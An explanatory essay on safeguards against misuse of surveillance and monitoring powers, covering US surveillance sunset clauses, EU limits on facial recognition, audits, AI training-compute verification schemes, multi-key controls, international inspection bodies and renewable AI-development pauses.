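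Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to make any organisation hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists six extensions between 2005 and 2011. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress revived it a day later with new limits. It expired again in March 2020, and Congress never revived it. According to the digital rights group EFF, it expired because lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms.

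Seven months later the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told two senators that the FBI had not used the expired powers in any investigation begun after the deadline, and had not used the president's own authority to replace them. It complained of "critical gaps". The expiry did remove a power, but not completely, because an exception covered investigations that had already begun. The FBI used this exception in a limited number of cases, and it could apply for a long time, since some investigations of foreign spies last for decades. The NSA had already ended the most controversial use of the powers, its phone records programme, in 2019, before the deadline. The programme had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

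Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect whatever Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search it without a warrant. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Michigan Public reported that Republican defections defeated five-year and 18-month extensions this spring. Congress passed two short extensions, then let the law lapse on 12 June.

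The collection continued anyway. A court had approved another year of it in March, and existing orders stay valid after the law ends, so it can run until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). But two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, a kind of substitute the FBI avoided in 2020.

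An expiry date is a much weaker safeguard if lawmakers can't reject the renewal without also rejecting the annual defence bill. This could happen with Section 702, a US surveillance law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets. One option is to attach the renewal to the defence bill. In a letter described in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), 27 groups object to the early renewal and say they expect the next Congress to be more willing to require a warrant.

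Even so, the deadlines have given reformers some leverage. A court opinion published in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for people arrested at racial justice protests. The law was due to expire that year, and in 2024 Congress wrote stricter approval rules into the renewal. The FBI's searches for Americans fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Some of that drop came from changes the FBI made itself before the renewal, though it knew Congress would soon vote.

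### Europe's limits on live facial recognition

Expiry dates limit how long a power lasts. The European Union's AI Act limits what police may do with live facial recognition in the first place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers systems that identify people at a distance, in real time, in places open to the public and for law enforcement. All four conditions must hold. Police may still use such a system for three purposes:

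- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of terrorism;
- to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants these exceptions has to pass its own law first. Police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. London's police scan crowds for thousands of wanted people at once, which would be hard to fit into these rules.

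Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, reported on 31 July that the EU had warned the Italian government that its facial recognition plan broke the Act. The cabinet approved a modified decree on 4 August, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The final version kept the basic system, but *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) lists several added protections, including review by both a prosecutor and a judge and a ban on permanent biometric archives. By 1 October, the system was live, according to McConvey (2026) in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*.

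The Act changed Italy's rules before the cameras came on, whereas Australians had to wait more than three years for a court case to end Robodebt. Two months of use is too short a time to show whether judges ever refuse a request.

The ban also has large gaps. It does not apply to national security agencies. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* notes that it also omits retrospective identification, where police record a crowd and look for matches later. Weaker procedural rules apply to that practice, although the result for a protester may be much the same. An article on Verfassungsblog warns that the exceptions could let police look for people they have "targeted" but who are not suspects in any investigation.

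Hungary showed how little time there may be for a legal challenge. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, even though attending carried only a fine. Many lawyers thought this broke the AI Act, but no European authority had stopped it by June, when more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest. The police then announced that they would not fine the marchers. The size of the crowd seems to have protected people more than the Act did.

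### Audits and appeals

Government reviewers who could read the FBI's search records found much of the misuse. Similarly, in 2019 the Los Angeles police's inspector general examined a programme that scored people as "chronic offenders" and sent officers to watch them. Many people on the list had little or no record of violent crime, and officers had chosen them inconsistently. The department ended the programme within weeks. The inspector general had access to the files, worked for a civilian commission and published the findings. Local campaigners had also been demanding an inquiry for months. An auditor hired by the police and reporting privately to them would probably have achieved less.

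Unlike an audit, which looks for patterns, an appeal helps one person. European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects made by software alone. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can demand human review. Companies have tried to comply by having an employee approve the software's decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court rejected that defence in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A separate directive sets a similar but weaker rule for police.

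Neither right helps someone who doesn't know that the decision happened. Since 1968, American wiretap law has required the authorities to notify the target, normally within 90 days of the end of the wiretap, though a judge can postpone the notice. A government could apply the same rule to searches of license plate records or chatbot conversations. It would have to send many more notices, but software could send them.

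### Can a developer prove a fact about a model without showing it?

Auditors usually see the material they check, so a country might reject an entire treaty to keep a rival's inspectors away from its companies' models. Computer scientists are developing checks that reveal only whether someone followed a rule.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations. One design, which builds on Yonadav Shavit's idea of fingerprinting a model during training, would work like this:

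1. The developer saves the model's state 10,000 times during training. It runs each saved state, and the data used since the last one, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file changes the whole string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.
2. The developer sends inspectors the strings as it goes. They learn almost nothing from them, but the developer can no longer invent a different history.
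3. When training ends, the inspectors pick 60 of the 10,000 intervals at random.
4. A sealed computer, which both sides have examined, loads the saved state and data for each of the 60. It checks them against the strings, repeats the training and checks that it arrives at the next saved state. It also counts the operations.
5. The computer reports "yes" or "no" and erases everything else.

Repeating 60 intervals takes only 0.6% of the original computation. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

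A "yes" shows that the declared run kept the rule, but the developer might have trained another model in secret, so inspectors also have to account for how the chips were used. For example, 16,000 chips running for 68 days provide about 26 million chip-hours. If the declared run used 20 million of them, somebody has to explain the other 6 million. Rounding is also a problem, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order get very slightly different results, which is enough to produce a completely different string. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training down. Each side also has to believe that the other has not tampered with the sealed computer.

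A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that computer. The developer publishes a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without learning anything else. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for the training of a network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took about an eighth of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. At that speed, the roughly one million steps a large language model needs would take more than 28 years, and Llama 3.1 has 40,000 times as many parameters as the network they tested.

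Researchers have built working versions of the hashing, the repeated training and the small proofs. The complete system, with rival states checking each other's largest data centres, is still a proposal.

These methods limit what inspectors learn, but not which rule the machine checks. The same sealed computer could just as easily confirm that a model had never been trained on a banned book. If outsiders can't see the rule, a yes-or-no answer could make misuse harder to notice, so a treaty would need to require the code the machine runs to be published.

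### Data that never leaves the device

Another way to prevent misuse is never to collect the data in one place. Function creep is much harder when there is no central list to hand over. Several countries' COVID apps worked like this. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and when someone tested positive, the other phones downloaded that person's codes and checked for matches themselves. Germany's Corona-Warn-App used this design, so the police in Mainz, who got witnesses' names from a different app, could not have got them from this one.

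Local processing has the same weakness as the sealed computer, because somebody still chooses what to look for. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its iCloud service. Apple would learn about an account only after around 30 matches. The design would have protected people's other photographs quite well, but it could not have prevented changes to the list. Security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add other pictures, such as protest posters. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022.

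### Controls that need several keys

A dangerous control, such as a switch that turns off chips, can require several people to act together. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together, while any fewer learn nothing. If two holders must agree, the secret can be the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret. If three holders must agree, a parabola replaces the line.

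Shared keys like these are in everyday use. The organisation that manages internet addresses keeps the master key for the domain name system in secure equipment, and at least three of seven volunteers from different countries must take part before anyone can use it. No AI chip has such a control yet, and Vitalik Buterin's weekly permit, which three international bodies would have to sign, is only a proposal.

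Requiring more keys makes misuse less likely but deadlock more likely. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of agreeing to misuse the control and a 10% chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of deadlock in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree looks like a good compromise, but only if they decide independently. The US government planned to split its spare keys to the Clipper Chip between two agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Both answered to the president, so the split offered little protection against a president who wanted the keys.

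### Who inspects the inspectors?

An international body with its own inspectors and the power to shut down data centres could become the tyranny it was meant to prevent. Diplomats faced this problem when they tried to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority, and it rejected the plan.

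The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker. Its inspectors can measure and report, but its board has to refer a serious violation to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The agency has never come close to seizing power. It also could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006, even though it had reported the country for violations in 1993.

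Since 1991, a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, so neither country depends on a distant authority that it can't watch. In response to the spying scandal in Iraq, the UN set up a new inspection body in 1999 whose staff worked for the UN rather than for governments that lent them out.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body with little power of its own. The body would certify whether each country regulates its AI companies properly, and member countries would refuse to buy AI-dependent goods from uncertified countries or sell them chips. Because the members would enforce these restrictions themselves, a member that thought the body had become corrupt could stop following its decisions. However, a few large countries could also protect a violator by continuing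 to trade with it.

### Would short, renewable commitments be safer?

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests starting with commitments much smaller than a 20-year ban. The country that leads in AI would pause frontier development for one month. The pause would then end unless the country decided to extend it, first by another month and later by several. MacAskill thinks one country could do this alone without losing its lead. It would also make each decision with new evidence and better AI advice, whereas a 20-year ban would rely on what people knew at the start. Any monitoring that checks the pause could have the same deadline.

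One objection is that each renewal makes the next one easier. In the comments on the essay, OscarD predicts that people who want fast progress will see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to a very long one, and that openly saying the pause might be extended could make it harder to win support. Jacob Watts makes a similar point about MacAskill's other example, a convention that meets for a month and adopts a constitution for a year while it keeps negotiating. Watts thinks this describes a world that locks itself in by longer and longer steps.

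The odds of the pause lasting depend on whether renewal becomes a habit. If every monthly vote has a 20% chance of ending the pause, the chance of twelve extensions in a row is about 7%. If the chance of ending it halves after each extension, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, there is about a 65% chance that the pause never ends. MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity works the same way, except that the pause can become permanent without anyone seeking power.

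South Africa has already tried monthly renewal, during COVID. It declared a state of disaster in March 2020, and after the first three months a minister could extend it one month at a time by publishing a notice. The state of disaster lasted until April 2022. By contrast, the US surveillance powers in Sections 215 and 702 both lapsed after many renewals, because keeping them required a majority in both houses of Congress. Renewal probably becomes routine most easily when one official can do it alone.

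South Africa's constitution has a better design, but the government avoided it by using the disaster law. Parliament can extend a formal state of emergency once by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60% of the members. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed raising the requirement further, to 70% and then 80%. Each renewal would then be harder than the last, which answers the objection. A rising threshold would also let a minority end a pause that was still necessary, so it suits powers for which the greater danger is that they last too long.

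### Five tests for a monitoring proposal

These safeguards suggest five questions to ask before a system starts. The table applies them to Flock's licence-plate readers and to the Chip Security Act, the American bill on tracking exported AI chips.

| Test | Chip Security Act | Flock's plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it watch? | Owners of exported AI chips, mostly companies | Almost every driver who passes |
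| Can it be switched off? | Yes in law, but chips already sold may keep the tracking feature | Yes, though some towns had to unplug or cover the cameras |
| Who can switch it off? | Congress and the president, but not the foreign owners it watches | The council or police chief, for that town's cameras only |
| What remains afterwards? | Location records and a working design for tracking chips | Any records that other agencies have copied |
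| Can its critics still organise? | Yes | So far, although the records can show who drove to a meeting |

The chip bill does well on the first and last tests. It does worse on the third, because the operator of a data centre in Malaysia has no representation in Congress and can only complain, comply or buy other chips. An expiry date would help, as would a rule requiring the Commerce Department to delete old location records.

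Flock's system watches far more people, but they can vote for the councils that pay for it, which has made it easier to remove than its scale would suggest. Towns are also learning to check that it is gone. The Crow's Nest digest of 2 November lists a vote in Lockport to remove every Flock camera and ban new ones, and an audit in Alexandria, Virginia, to confirm that the city's cameras had stopped reading plates. Alexandria's police were due to conduct that audit themselves, so residents still had to rely on the police's own account.

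The fourth test is easy to neglect when a system is popular. France ended its two-year state of emergency in November 2017, but only after parliament had put versions of the main emergency police powers into ordinary law. Those powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021.

A proposal that fails the last test should not go ahead even if it passes the others. The other safeguards depend on people to request the search logs, bring the lawsuit and persuade a majority to let a law expire. If the system can identify those people early and its operators are free to act on what they see, those safeguards will not work in practice.
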